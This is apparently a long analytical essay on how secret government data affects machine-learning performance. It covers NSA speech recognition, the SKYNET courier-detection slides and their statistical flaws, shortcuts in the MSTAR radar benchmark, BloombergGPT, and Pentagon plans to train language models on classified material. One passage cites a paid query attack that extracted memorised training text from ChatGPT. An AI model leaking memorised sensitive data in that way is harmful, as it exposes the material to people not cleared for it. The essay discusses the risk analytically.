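The working group used Byblos to compare models trained on DARPA's public recordings with models trained on the NSA's own. The public models did about 20 percentage points worse on the American English that the NSA monitored for communications security than on public test speech. Training on the NSA's own transcribed recordings reduced this gap by about 13 points, and nobody could explain the remaining 7. The transcripts of secret recordings therefore gave the agency a system that no outsider could have matched on the agency's own material.

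Such data was slow and expensive to make. Careful transcription cost about £1,500 per hour of speech, and by 2009 GCHQ and the Security Service had transcribed only 75 hours of intercept between them. By comparison, IBM trained on nearly 2,000 hours of public telephone speech in 2015. Secrecy limited sharing even between allies, and the NSA had "considerable difficulty" releasing intercept to GCHQ. GCHQ hoped to receive the trained models instead, and chose the same software partly for that reason.

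The British agencies also tested three commercial systems on 56 hours of intercepted, mostly Northern Irish speech:

| System | Word error rate | Share of words correct |
|---|---|---|
| BBN (Byblos) | 63% | 42% |
| IBM (Attila) | 82% | 32% |
| SAIL Labs | 101% | 20% |

After retuning, BBN's error rate fell to 60 percent and IBM's to 76. IBM had narrowly beaten BBN and its partner Cambridge in the latest DARPA evaluation, but it did worse than BBN on the secret material. The group suspected that this was partly because its IBM engineer was inexperienced and BBN had spent years adapting Byblos to intercept, and it warned against choosing a system based on one experiment. Still, the open benchmark was evidently a better guide to which methods worked than to which product would do best on intercepted calls.

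The gap between an error rate of 60 percent on the intercepted calls and 15 percent on Switchboard is weak evidence of who was ahead, because the calls were in an accent that the recognizers handled badly and both speakers were merged on one track. Commercial users saw similar drops in accuracy. According to a slide from ISIP, error rates in the field are typically two to four times those in an evaluation. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) still doubted that very low benchmark error rates carried over to real conversations.

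The working group's forecast is the best evidence against the idea that the NSA secretly had better methods. In 2009 the group expected progress to level off as accuracy on public or cooperative speech approached 90 percent, and thought accuracy on intercepted speech might never get much beyond 80 percent with the technology of the time. Two years later researchers published results showing large gains from deep neural networks, and by 2015 IBM had passed the expected plateau. If the NSA already had such networks in 2009, GCHQ, its closest partner and a user of the same software, apparently did not know. The NSA could have kept them from GCHQ, but that would have been odd while GCHQ was spending money on the older technology.

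The government's open funding of speech research also suggests that it had no secret solution, since it would then have had less reason to pay universities to look for one. In 2011 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, announced the Babel programme for recognizing any language quickly, while DARPA's RATS programme dealt with noisy and degraded speech. Complaints in the NSA newsletter that year were about the same problems.

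The NSA therefore contributed to public research as well as drawing on it. It helped to steer DARPA's evaluations, and outside laboratories improved the tools that the NSA later bought, but it did not share its intercepts. Steve Young, a Cambridge professor, told The Intercept that nobody without vetting would get close to the real data. The British group also complained that DARPA's results were not public. The complaint can't have been true of every round, since NIST released the results for 2000 and IBM published its score for 2004, but it suggests that the common task method had become less open.

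### How SKYNET worked

SKYNET also began with data that only an intelligence agency could have. The main source is NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of twenty slides dated 5 June. The team started with a handful of phones that it believed al-Qaeda's couriers used, and wanted to find other phones whose users behaved the same way. It looked only at metadata, which records when and where phones connected but not what anyone said.

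The team took every "selector" (an identifier for a phone or SIM card) seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million. Press reports, including Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), described these as 55 million people, but one person can have several SIM cards and several people can share a phone.

The team used the metadata to compute 80 features of how each selector travelled and made calls. The first detector averaged the known couriers' features and ranked other selectors by how close they were to that average. It did badly. When the team set it to identify half the couriers, it also flagged 20 percent of ordinary selectors, while random guessing would have flagged 50 percent.

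The second detector was a random forest, a published and widely used method. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone made more than a certain number of calls on the road. A random forest builds many trees, each from a different random sample of the examples and features, and combines their votes. The team trained it on the known couriers and 100,000 randomly chosen selectors whose users it assumed were innocent. At the same miss rate of 50 percent, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.18 percent.

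To get more training examples, the team then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these cut the false-alarm rate to 0.008 percent.

### The base rate

A false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent sounds small, but the system was searching a very large population for very few people:

0.0018 × 55,000,000 = 99,000 selectors.

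The better version, with a false-positive rate of 0.008 percent, would wrongly flag 4,400 phones. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many courier phones there were. If there were 100, a figure invented for illustration, both versions would catch 50 of them. About one in 2,000 phones flagged by the first version would belong to a courier, compared with about one in 90 for the better version. The region would need about 8,800 courier phones for half of the phones flagged by the better version to belong to couriers.

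The slides describe a ranking of selectors, and the team examined the top of it. The NSA is not known to have drawn up a list of 99,000. Of the 500 highest-scoring selectors, 21 were already "tasked", meaning under NSA surveillance, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. The team took this as a sign that it was on the right track. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agency can have an innocent person under surveillance. The extra training numbers also came from intelligence reports, so some may already have been tasked, and the slides don't mention removing them from the count.

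Among selectors that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has "absolutely" denied, as SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports. A reporter who interviews militants travels to the same places as a courier, so the two are hard to tell apart from metadata alone.

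### How the team tested it

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized the testing when Ars Technica showed him the slides in 2016. He pointed out that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on. He said the NSA's accuracy estimate was worthless if it had used the same records for both. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes him calling the methods "ridiculously optimistic".

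His conditional objection doesn't apply to the couriers. According to the slides, the team had seven pairs of phone number and SIM card. It held out each pair in turn, trained on the other six and checked whether the detector found the missing one, a standard procedure called cross-validation. For the innocent selectors, the slides list 100,000 random ones for training and 100,000 for testing but don't specify whether they were the same. A random forest can come close to memorizing its training examples, so if the two sets were the same, the reported false-alarm rates are much too low.

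Ball's point about numbers holds either way. A 50 percent miss rate on seven pairs means finding three or four of them, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. Some of the couriers seem to have belonged to the same groups, since the slides show them clustering together. If so, a held-out courier's associates were still in the training data, which made the test easier than finding a stranger.

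The detector's measured accuracy also depended heavily on the comparison group. In early experiments the simple detector had an equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where misses and false alarms are equally common) of 10 to 20 percent, but it did "much worse" when the team compared couriers only with selectors that had stayed in the region. The team tried several scores, which gave conflicting results. The extra training data cut false alarms by a factor of more than twenty, but slightly worsened the score for how high a held-out courier ranked, from 1/9.9 to 1/14. The closing slide pairs the better false-alarm rate with a ranking score of about 1/10, which matches the version without the extra data.

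Press accounts linked SKYNET to deaths from drone strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian had questioned whether and how SKYNET's output was used for targeting. The article suggests that such tools were more likely one of several sources that informed human decisions. The slides support this caution, since they never mention strikes and describe their findings as preliminary. A second presentation, also titled *SKYNET*, lists courier models alongside frequent SIM swapping and visits to airports. The scores could still have done harm, because a false positive can mislead an analyst. An American court dismissed a related lawsuit by the journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem after the government invoked state secrets, so the case did not reveal how the agency used the programme.

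### What the benchmark contributed

The open tests gave the voice programme a way to find out when it was wrong. NIST chose the recordings and the scoring measure, so a laboratory could not switch to a comparison group or measure that made its results look better. The tests contained enough words for a difference of a few points to be meaningful, and rival companies had good reason to look for mistakes. British agencies later used the same measure in their own secret trial, so they could immediately see how far performance on intercepted speech fell short.

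SKYNET's developers chose the test, the comparison group and the scores, and the slides contain no mention of an independent check, even one within the agency. The method was as public as any in speech recognition, so the developers did not lack access to open research.

However, an open benchmark might not have been possible for SKYNET. Anyone can check a transcript against a recording, but only the NSA could say who was a courier, and it might have been wrong. The agency also had very few examples, and publishing them would have warned the people it was looking for. A partly released benchmark (as with radar images) or a secret one run by another office (as with today's frontier models) might have revealed the problems with scores and comparison groups, but neither would have provided more couriers to test on.

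Snowden's files end in 2013, and the latest of these documents is from June 2012, so they can't show whether the NSA kept up with public speech recognition after neural networks transformed it. SPYSCAPE asked the agency whether it still used SKYNET or a variant, and got no answer.

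## Radar target recognition: a benchmark released in part

Nobody outside the NSA could test a system like SKYNET, but outside researchers have long had military data for testing programs that recognize vehicles in radar images. DARPA and the US Air Force collected this data set, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), in the 1990s and released only part of it. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR. Civilian research on radar recognition has therefore depended heavily on which images the military chose to release.

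### What the public received

A synthetic-aperture radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. It works at night and in any weather. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points where its surfaces reflect the pulses back, with a dark shadow behind it where the pulses could not reach. The surrounding ground appears as irregular speckle, called clutter. The bright points change greatly depending on which side of the vehicle faces the radar and on the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down.

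The public images come from two collections, one near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and one at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, lists 17,096 images of ten vehicle types and one test object. The types include tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The images are less varied than their number suggests, because they show only 22 individual vehicles. Eleven are T-72 tanks and three are BMP-2 infantry carriers, so each of the other eight types is a single vehicle imaged hundreds of times. Only four types appear at depression angles of 30 and 45 degrees. The public images of the other six were taken only at 15 and 17 degrees.

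Less is known about what the military kept. Liu and colleagues note that the military did not release all the images and that most of the public ones come from one location, although the programme used three areas of grassland. Keydel, Lee and Moore wrote in 1996 that the programme would test recognition under "extended operating conditions" designed to reflect real battlefields, but the public images provide only limited coverage of these conditions.

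In the standard test, researchers train a network on images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. For eight of the ten vehicle types, the training and test images show the same individual vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that deep learning methods had passed 99 percent accuracy by 2023. The test answers are also public, and *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, warns that developers can tune their methods to the test images. It recommends a new test with hidden answers, which speech researchers already had under the common task method.

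### How much of the score comes from the vehicle

Schumacher and colleagues gave the first warnings in 2004 and 2005. They showed that several recognition methods scored well because the training and test images shared the same clutter, and they advised against expecting such results in real conditions. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed and adds new ones.

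Some of these experiments hide the vehicle and measure how often a network can still identify it. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it was right more than 40 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. Shaya blanked the central 96 × 96 pixels of every 128 × 128 image in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and the network still scored 73.3 percent. With a smaller 64-pixel square blanked, it scored 74.9 percent, so the useful information is not confined to the ground right next to the vehicle. Shaya's work is a single-author preprint, but the code is public and the finding agrees with the earlier ones.

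A network that can use the background may not do so when it also sees the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues tested this with a network that scored 98 percent on whole images. Its accuracy fell to 33 percent when they removed the clutter from the test images, and to 27 percent when they removed the vehicle instead. Some of that fall may have come from the blank areas, which were unlike anything the network had seen in training. Geng and colleagues replaced the clutter in the test images with other clutter, and accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 percent. A network that Shaya trained on the vehicle with only a little ground around it scored 98.5 percent. The vehicle alone is therefore almost enough to solve the test, but networks trained on whole images do not learn to rely only on it.

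Li and colleagues measured how much each part of the image contributes to a correct answer. They divided the image into clutter (*C*), vehicle (*V*) and shadow (*S*), and replaced parts of it with noise. If *v* is the network's score for the right answer when it sees only the parts in brackets, the contribution of the clutter is its Shapley value, a weighted average of what the clutter adds to every combination of the other parts:

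⅓[*v*(*C*) − *v*(none)] + ⅙[*v*(*C*,*V*) − *v*(*V*)] + ⅙[*v*(*C*,*S*) − *v*(*S*)] + ⅓[*v*(*C*,*V*,*S*) − *v*(*V*,*S*)].

The eight networks tested had accuracies between 93 and 98 percent. Clutter contributed between 27 and 50 percent of the total. Its share was largest in the most accurate network, where the vehicle contributed only 27 percent, but the network with the smallest clutter share was the third most accurate. A developer could not have told from the accuracies alone which networks were recognizing vehicles.

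It isn't clear why the grass around a vehicle reveals its type. Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and moisture of vegetation affect the echo, so vehicles imaged on different patches or days could have distinctive backgrounds. They found that the contrast between vehicle and clutter differed among the ten vehicle types, and that these differences were much the same in the training and test images. When they evened out the contrast, networks used the clutter less, but the larger ones still relied on its texture. Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain the pattern are not public.

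The partial release may not have created this flaw, since the withheld images could share it, but it made the flaw harder to see. If images of all ten types from a second site had been public, anyone could have trained a network on images from one site and tested it on images from the other. One of the early warnings came from comparing MSTAR with a data set from the British defence company QinetiQ. Still, outsiders could find the problem only because some of the data was public, and many kept using the benchmark for two decades after the first warnings.

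### Testing on new ground

Later data sets filled some of the gaps. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* presents radar images of model military vehicles. The images were made at Cranfield University in response to the finding that some methods did well on MSTAR even with the targets hidden. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes a US set that pairs simulated radar images with real ones. As with MSTAR, a portion is available to the public, and the whole set is available to US government agencies and their contractors.

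The largest open set of radar images of vehicles, ATRNet-STAR, comes from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. A radar on a drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil, at four depression angles. Liu and colleagues report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, so the set has about 97,000 distinct images. Liu and colleagues tested ten recognition methods on the set, where guessing would score 2.5 percent.

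| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% | SARATR-X |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | SARATR-X |
| Polarization of the radar waves | 84.6% | SARATR-X |
| Depression angle (15° to 30–60°) | 43.1% | ConvNeXt |
| Scene (open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 33.6% | HDANet |
| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 29.0% | ViT |

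The best methods on the random split did badly when the scene changed. SARATR-X, which its developers had pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, fell to 19.5 percent, and ConvNeXt fell from 96.0 to 16.5 percent. HDANet, which also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, was well behind both on the random split.

Shaya's experiments show that varied training images alone do not stop a network from using the background. On the random split, ConvNeXt still scored 63.3 percent with the vehicle blanked out, because the test images came from the same five scenes as the training images. SARATR-X scored 67.5 percent, so pre-training on radar images had, if anything, made it rely more on the background. The dependence becomes visible only when the network is tested on a new scene. In that test, ConvNeXt scored 22.8 percent on whole images but 30.8 percent when given only the vehicle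 and a little ground around it.

However, the background explains only a small part of the failure. Shaya's network scored 96.8 percent on new images from the scenes it had trained on. It lost 74 points when the scene changed, and hiding most of the background recovered only eight of them. Buildings and trees also block or distort a vehicle's echo. A civilian researcher who had completely solved MSTAR's background problem would still have had most of the failure left to fix, with little evidence of it in the public images.

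### Publishing data to attract outside help

Two US agencies used a partial release differently in 2018. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the military and intelligence services, and DIUx, the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies, organized a contest called xView. They wanted new methods for national security and disaster response, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). Entrants had to find and label objects such as trucks, ships, cargo planes and storage tanks. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a set of more than a million labelled objects in 60 classes, across more than 1,400 square kilometres.

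*Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) explains that xView's organizers withheld some of the images to score the entries. Outsiders had no such way to test their methods on MSTAR's withheld images. An agency gives away little secret information by running a contest like xView, whose images came from WorldView-3, a commercial satellite, and so did not reveal what American spy satellites can see. The agency also learns which methods work and can retrain the best of them on its own images. It is unclear how much of the entrants' work NGA went on to use.

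The contest data had its own faults. Some classes had hundreds of thousands of examples and others fewer than a thousand. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) repeats complaints that the classes overlapped and the labels were inconsistent, with some ships, for example, lacking the label for maritime vessels. A network could therefore lose points for a correct answer, but outsiders could see these errors and allow for them.

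### What is known about military systems

The weakness of the public benchmark does not show that classified systems work better. The most detailed public account of a military system comes from Sandia National Laboratories, the US nuclear-weapons laboratory whose radar collected the MSTAR images. In the slide deck *Next-Gen SAR ATR*, Bray and Erteza (2021) describe Sandia's radar recognition as field-tested, citing the F-35 fighter and a test aircraft for JointSTARS, an airborne system for watching ground movements. They rate it at the top of the government's technical readiness scale but give no accuracy figures from the field. They also write that "clutter rejection is not good enough" in Sandia's older system. That admission is more credible than their general praise, though it also helps to justify replacing the older system.

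Sandia's newer system uses a template for each vehicle type, built from radar echoes that its developers simulate from a computer-aided design model. It therefore doesn't need a secret collection of radar images for training. The templates should also avoid MSTAR's main flaw, because a design model doesn't include the grass of a particular field. However, simulated echoes differ from real ones, which is a weakness of the method. If Sandia's system does outperform the public networks, the reason may be its method or its vehicle models rather than withheld radar images.

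Bray and Erteza also report a preliminary experiment with the public MSTAR images. Sandia trained a network to separate vehicles from natural clutter using nine of the ten vehicle types, then added the tenth, a bulldozer, in the test. The network was right 99.91 percent of the time and recognized every bulldozer image as a target. But MSTAR's public clutter images all come from Alabama, while at least some of its vehicle images come from Florida. If Sandia used those clutter images, the network may partly have learned to tell the two sites apart.

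Independent testing would be better evidence. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (1999) describes three years of regular independent evaluations of the MSTAR programme, while the SKYNET slides mention no comparable evaluation. However, there seems to be no public audit or official test report that gives a fielded system's accuracy on unfamiliar terrain. The military has more images than the public and may well have better tests, so its systems could be ahead, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are, or by how much.

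Even a classified programme cannot image every foreign vehicle from every angle. Shaya simulated such a gap with ATRNet-STAR by training a network on 30 vehicle types at depression angles of 15 and 60 degrees, and on ten other types only at 15. When tested at 60 degrees, the network recognized those ten 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when its training included no vehicles at that angle. It labelled 89.5 percent of their images as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned that anything seen from 60 degrees must be one of them. A classified system that learns from examples could make the same mistake if its library had similar gaps, and it would report a familiar vehicle instead of an unknown one.

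## Private and classified training data: BloombergGPT and the Pentagon's plan

The radar images the military withheld could help with only one narrow task. Language models learn from all kinds of text, most of it from the public web, and governments hold reports, cables and transcripts that no company can collect. A model trained on both might be stronger than any public one. How much stronger depends on whether civilian developers are short of text, and on how much a private archive adds to a model already trained on the public web.

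### How much public text is left

The 2024 version of *Will We Run Out of Data?*, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. The estimate discounts low-quality text and allows for training on good text several times. The paper projects that the largest training sets will reach this size between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

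The date follows from the growth of training sets. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If training sets grew by a factor of 2.5 each year after that, they would pass 300 trillion tokens in a little over three years.

In 2022, Epoch first forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026. That was too pessimistic, partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to work about as well as books and articles, and because models lose little when trained on the same text a few times. Epoch's later forecast is harder to judge. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the estimated stock and one of the largest figures any developer has disclosed. The leading American companies don't disclose theirs, so they may be much closer to the limit.

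Developers have also found ways to need less human text, such as training on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a small model from late 2024, largely on synthetic data, much of it from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Phi-4 did better than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. But Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output gradually lose the rarer parts of what the first model learned. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this.

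The other way is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Nobody has to write out the solutions, but the problems need a reliable check, such as a program that runs the model's code. This works well for mathematics and programming but is less useful for judging a foreign government's intentions, because nobody can check the answer for years.

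Website owners have been closing off some of the public stock of training data. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined 14,000 web domains. It checked each site's robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated crawlers are asked to avoid. Within about a year, owners had used these files to fully close off some 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used training set, and 28 percent of the text from its best-maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and older copies of many pages are still in circulation, so the restrictions mainly limit access to new text. A classified programme has less reason to honour robots.txt requests, since nobody outside can inspect its training data.

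Obeying opt-outs seems to have little effect on model performance so far. In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without data from sites that had opted out, and found almost no difference in general knowledge. Performance did fall in specialized fields such as biomedicine when they also left out the major publishers.

The Common Pile, which Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues released in 2025, is a stricter test. It contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents and code. The team trained Comma, a seven-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens of it. Comma roughly matched Meta's first Llama model of the same size and training length. It solved about 37 percent of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 20 percent for Llama. On a test of everyday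 common sense, it scored 63 percent to Llama's 76, probably because openly licensed text contains few ordinary conversations and stories.

Openly licensed text was therefore enough to match a good small model from early 2023. Comma was far behind Qwen3's eight-billion-parameter model, but Qwen3 was trained on 36 times as much text, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of licences. The supply of public text has limited civilian models less than the early forecasts implied, and a state with a secret archive would relieve a shortage that developers have so far worked around.

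### A private archive against a larger general model

The closest measurable case of a secret archive comes from finance. In 2023 the data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, partly on an archive of financial documents it had collected since 2007. Shijie Wu, Ozan İrsoy and colleagues report in *BloombergGPT* that the archive supplied 363 billion tokens, 51 percent of the total, and that public data sets supplied the rest.

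Outsiders could get most of the material in Bloomberg's archive, but they lacked the company's selection of it. About 298 billion of the archive's tokens came from financial websites that Bloomberg had selected and crawled. News from other publishers, company filings and press releases made up most of the rest. Bloomberg's own writing came to about five billion tokens, less than one percent of everything the model trained on.

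Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with OpenAI's GPT-4 later that year, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* They ran GPT-4 themselves but took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, because Bloomberg had not released the model.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence of financial news is positive or negative | 51 | 86 |
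| Judging the tone of financial headlines and posts | 75 | 88 |
| Classifying headlines about the price of gold | 82 | 86 |
| Finding names of people, firms and places in loan agreements | 61 | 57 |
| Answering a series of questions that need arithmetic on company reports | 43 | 76 |

The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The others give F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. BloombergGPT scored highest on names and came close on gold headlines, but GPT-4 was well ahead where the task needed reasoning. GPT-4 scored 57 on names when given twenty worked examples and 36 when given none.

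GPT-4's lead is less precise than the table suggests. The two teams may not have used the same test questions in every task, and GPT-4's training data may have included some of the public test sets. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of data. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used roughly ninety times as much computation to train GPT-4 as Bloomberg used for its model. The scores do show that Bloomberg's private archive didn't make up for such a large difference in computation.

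A fairer test of the archive is Bloomberg's comparison with open models of the same generation. Across five public tasks, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 and the best of three open models averaged 54. When Bloomberg tested all four on judging tone in its internal material, such as its news and transcripts of company calls, BloombergGPT again averaged 62.5, but the best open model averaged 36. The archive added about 8 points on public tasks and 27 on internal ones. The NSA's speech recognizer had also improved through training on the agency's own recordings. Some of the 27 points may only reflect familiarity with Bloomberg's formats, and nobody has published GPT-4's scores on the internal tasks.

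Later studies in medicine suggest the same. In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. The medical models did better in 12 percent of comparisons and worse in 38 percent, and the rest were statistical ties. But most of the medical models had been further trained on published medical text, much of which the general models had probably already seen. In late 2025, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues found that general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat two specialist products for doctors on medical benchmarks.

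Hospital records, which really are private, gave a different result. For *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025), researchers at NYU Langone Health trained models on 80 billion tokens of the hospital's notes and a larger amount of web text. They tested the models on predictions such as whether a patient would return within 30 days or an insurer would refuse a claim. After fine-tuning, their model with one billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by about 4 to 7 points, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. The hospital built both the model and the test, so an outside check would be welcome, but the private data was clearly useful for predicting what happened at that hospital.

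Legal AI products usually give an unmodified model access to a private library. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT answered legal research questions about as accurately as three specialist products. The specialist products were better at citing suitable authorities, the task where a good library helps most.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

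In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that lists operational data among America's advantages over its rivals, according to Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. The strategy also orders wider access to data within the department. In March, MIT Technology Review reported that officials were discussing how to let AI companies train models on classified material. The Decoder's summary of that report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, calls it the first known sign that makers of language models might do this. Earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

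Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained on classified data in a data centre accredited for secret government work, producing a separate military version. The Pentagon would still own the data, though company staff with security clearances might see it in rare cases. The department would first test how well the training worked on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. A defence official who spoke on background expected the training to make models more accurate at certain tasks, according to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which reprints part of the report. The Pentagon did not comment, so the public account relies on unnamed sources.

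BloombergGPT's main handicap was that Bloomberg had to train it from scratch on a much smaller budget than OpenAI's. The Pentagon would avoid this by training a finished commercial model further on its own data, keeping the general ability that a company had already paid to develop. If this works, the military version could be better than the public one at military tasks when it is finished. It would then become outdated as newer models appeared, and the department would have to repeat the training each time it adopted one.

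Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. He was less worried about leaks to the public than about leaks inside the department. If everyone there used the same model, people could get information from it that they were not cleared to see.

This is where training differs most from retrieval, which the military already uses. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how a secure retrieval system works. An analyst who covers Iraq has a library containing only the documents she is cleared to read. When she asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the system searches that library by meaning and passes the relevant reports to a commercial model on a secure server. The model writes an answer from them. Many such systems then erase the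 exchange. If she asks about agents in China, the library holds nothing on the subject and the model has never been given any such report.

Training puts the information into the model's parameters, where no access rule can separate one report from another. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond told German. Raymond now runs a company that prepares documents for retrieval systems, so he gains if agencies prefer retrieval, but there is independent evidence of the risk. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages that it had memorized word for word from its training data. A model memorizes only a fraction of its training data, but nobody can tell a security officer in advance which fraction.

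An agency could train a separate model for each compartment of classified data, but each model would then learn from only part of the data. It could instead restrict a single model to people cleared for everything in it, which would leave few users. Both options reduce the benefit of training on classified data.

Retrieval also supplies facts surprisingly well. Oded Ovadia and colleagues at Microsoft asked small models multiple-choice questions about events after their training. One model, Mistral 7B, answered 48 percent correctly without help and 88 percent when it could look up relevant articles. With further training on the same articles instead, it answered only 50 percent correctly, or 59 percent when the team also trained it on many paraphrases. Training is more promising for skills than for facts. Examples of such skills are reading an unfamiliar kind of image and recognizing a pattern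 spread over more documents than a model can look up at once.

Since March there have been offers and studies, but no public sign that training on classified data has begun. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, reports that the agreements announced in May concern running the companies' models on classified networks. In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced a classified AI cloud for defence and intelligence agencies. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, places it in data centres accredited for secret work, and ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions* lists model training and fine-tuning among its services. So a supplier expects demand for classified training, but the offer doesn't show that any agency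 has bought it.

In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described "government-tuned" frontier models on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. The tuning is therefore not evidence of training on classified data. On 27 October the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, ordered an advisory board to study commercial AI on classified networks. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, one question for the board is how vendors could get access to customers' data on those networks. The department was apparently still working out this basic part of its plan seven months after the plan became public.

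### How much secret text there is

The amount of secret text matters less than people tend to assume. Barnett Koven of the contractor Accenture Federal Services told ChinaTalk, in an episode that his employer sponsored, that the State Department sends about 3,000 cables a day between its posts and Washington. If each has 1,000 tokens,

3,000 × 1,000 × 365 ≈ 1.1 billion tokens a year.

The assumed length is reasonable, though slightly low. The 251,287 cables that WikiLeaks obtained and began publishing in 2010 contained about 261 million words, or about 1,400 tokens per cable. About half of the cables were unclassified.

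A year of cables, at the lower figure, comes to about 1.1 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of one percent of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. The government's other classified reports, messages and transcripts must add up to far more, but even a thousand times as much text would be only 7 percent of Llama 3's total. There is too little secret text to replace the public web, and a classified programme that trained only on its own documents would have a weak model.

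A billion tokens is plenty for fine-tuning. NYU Langone's 80 billion tokens of notes, equivalent to about 73 years of cables, were enough to make a small model useful for the hospital's own predictions. An agency might similarly train a model on the style, abbreviations and conventions of its reports. Koven pointed out that models trained on the open internet haven't been trained on the specialized material that governments work with. The agency would therefore probably get a model that is better at its own paperwork and analysis, with about the same general ability as the public version.

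### Images, intercepts and sensor records

The totals are larger once recordings and images are counted. The NSA planned to index a million recorded segments a day with VoiceRT. If each lasts one minute and a model represents speech with 25 tokens a second, a plausible rate for current systems, a day's segments would come to 1.5 billion tokens, more than a year of State Department cables. Satellites, drones and underwater microphones produce far more data than these recordings.

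The public web is also a poorer substitute for sensor data than for text. Training on billions of web pages teaches a model most of what it needs to read a cable, but those pages contain few radar echoes, sonar recordings or intercepted radio signals, and ordinary photographs teach it only a little about them. A government may own nearly all the existing examples, and it cannot publish many of them without revealing what its sensors can detect.

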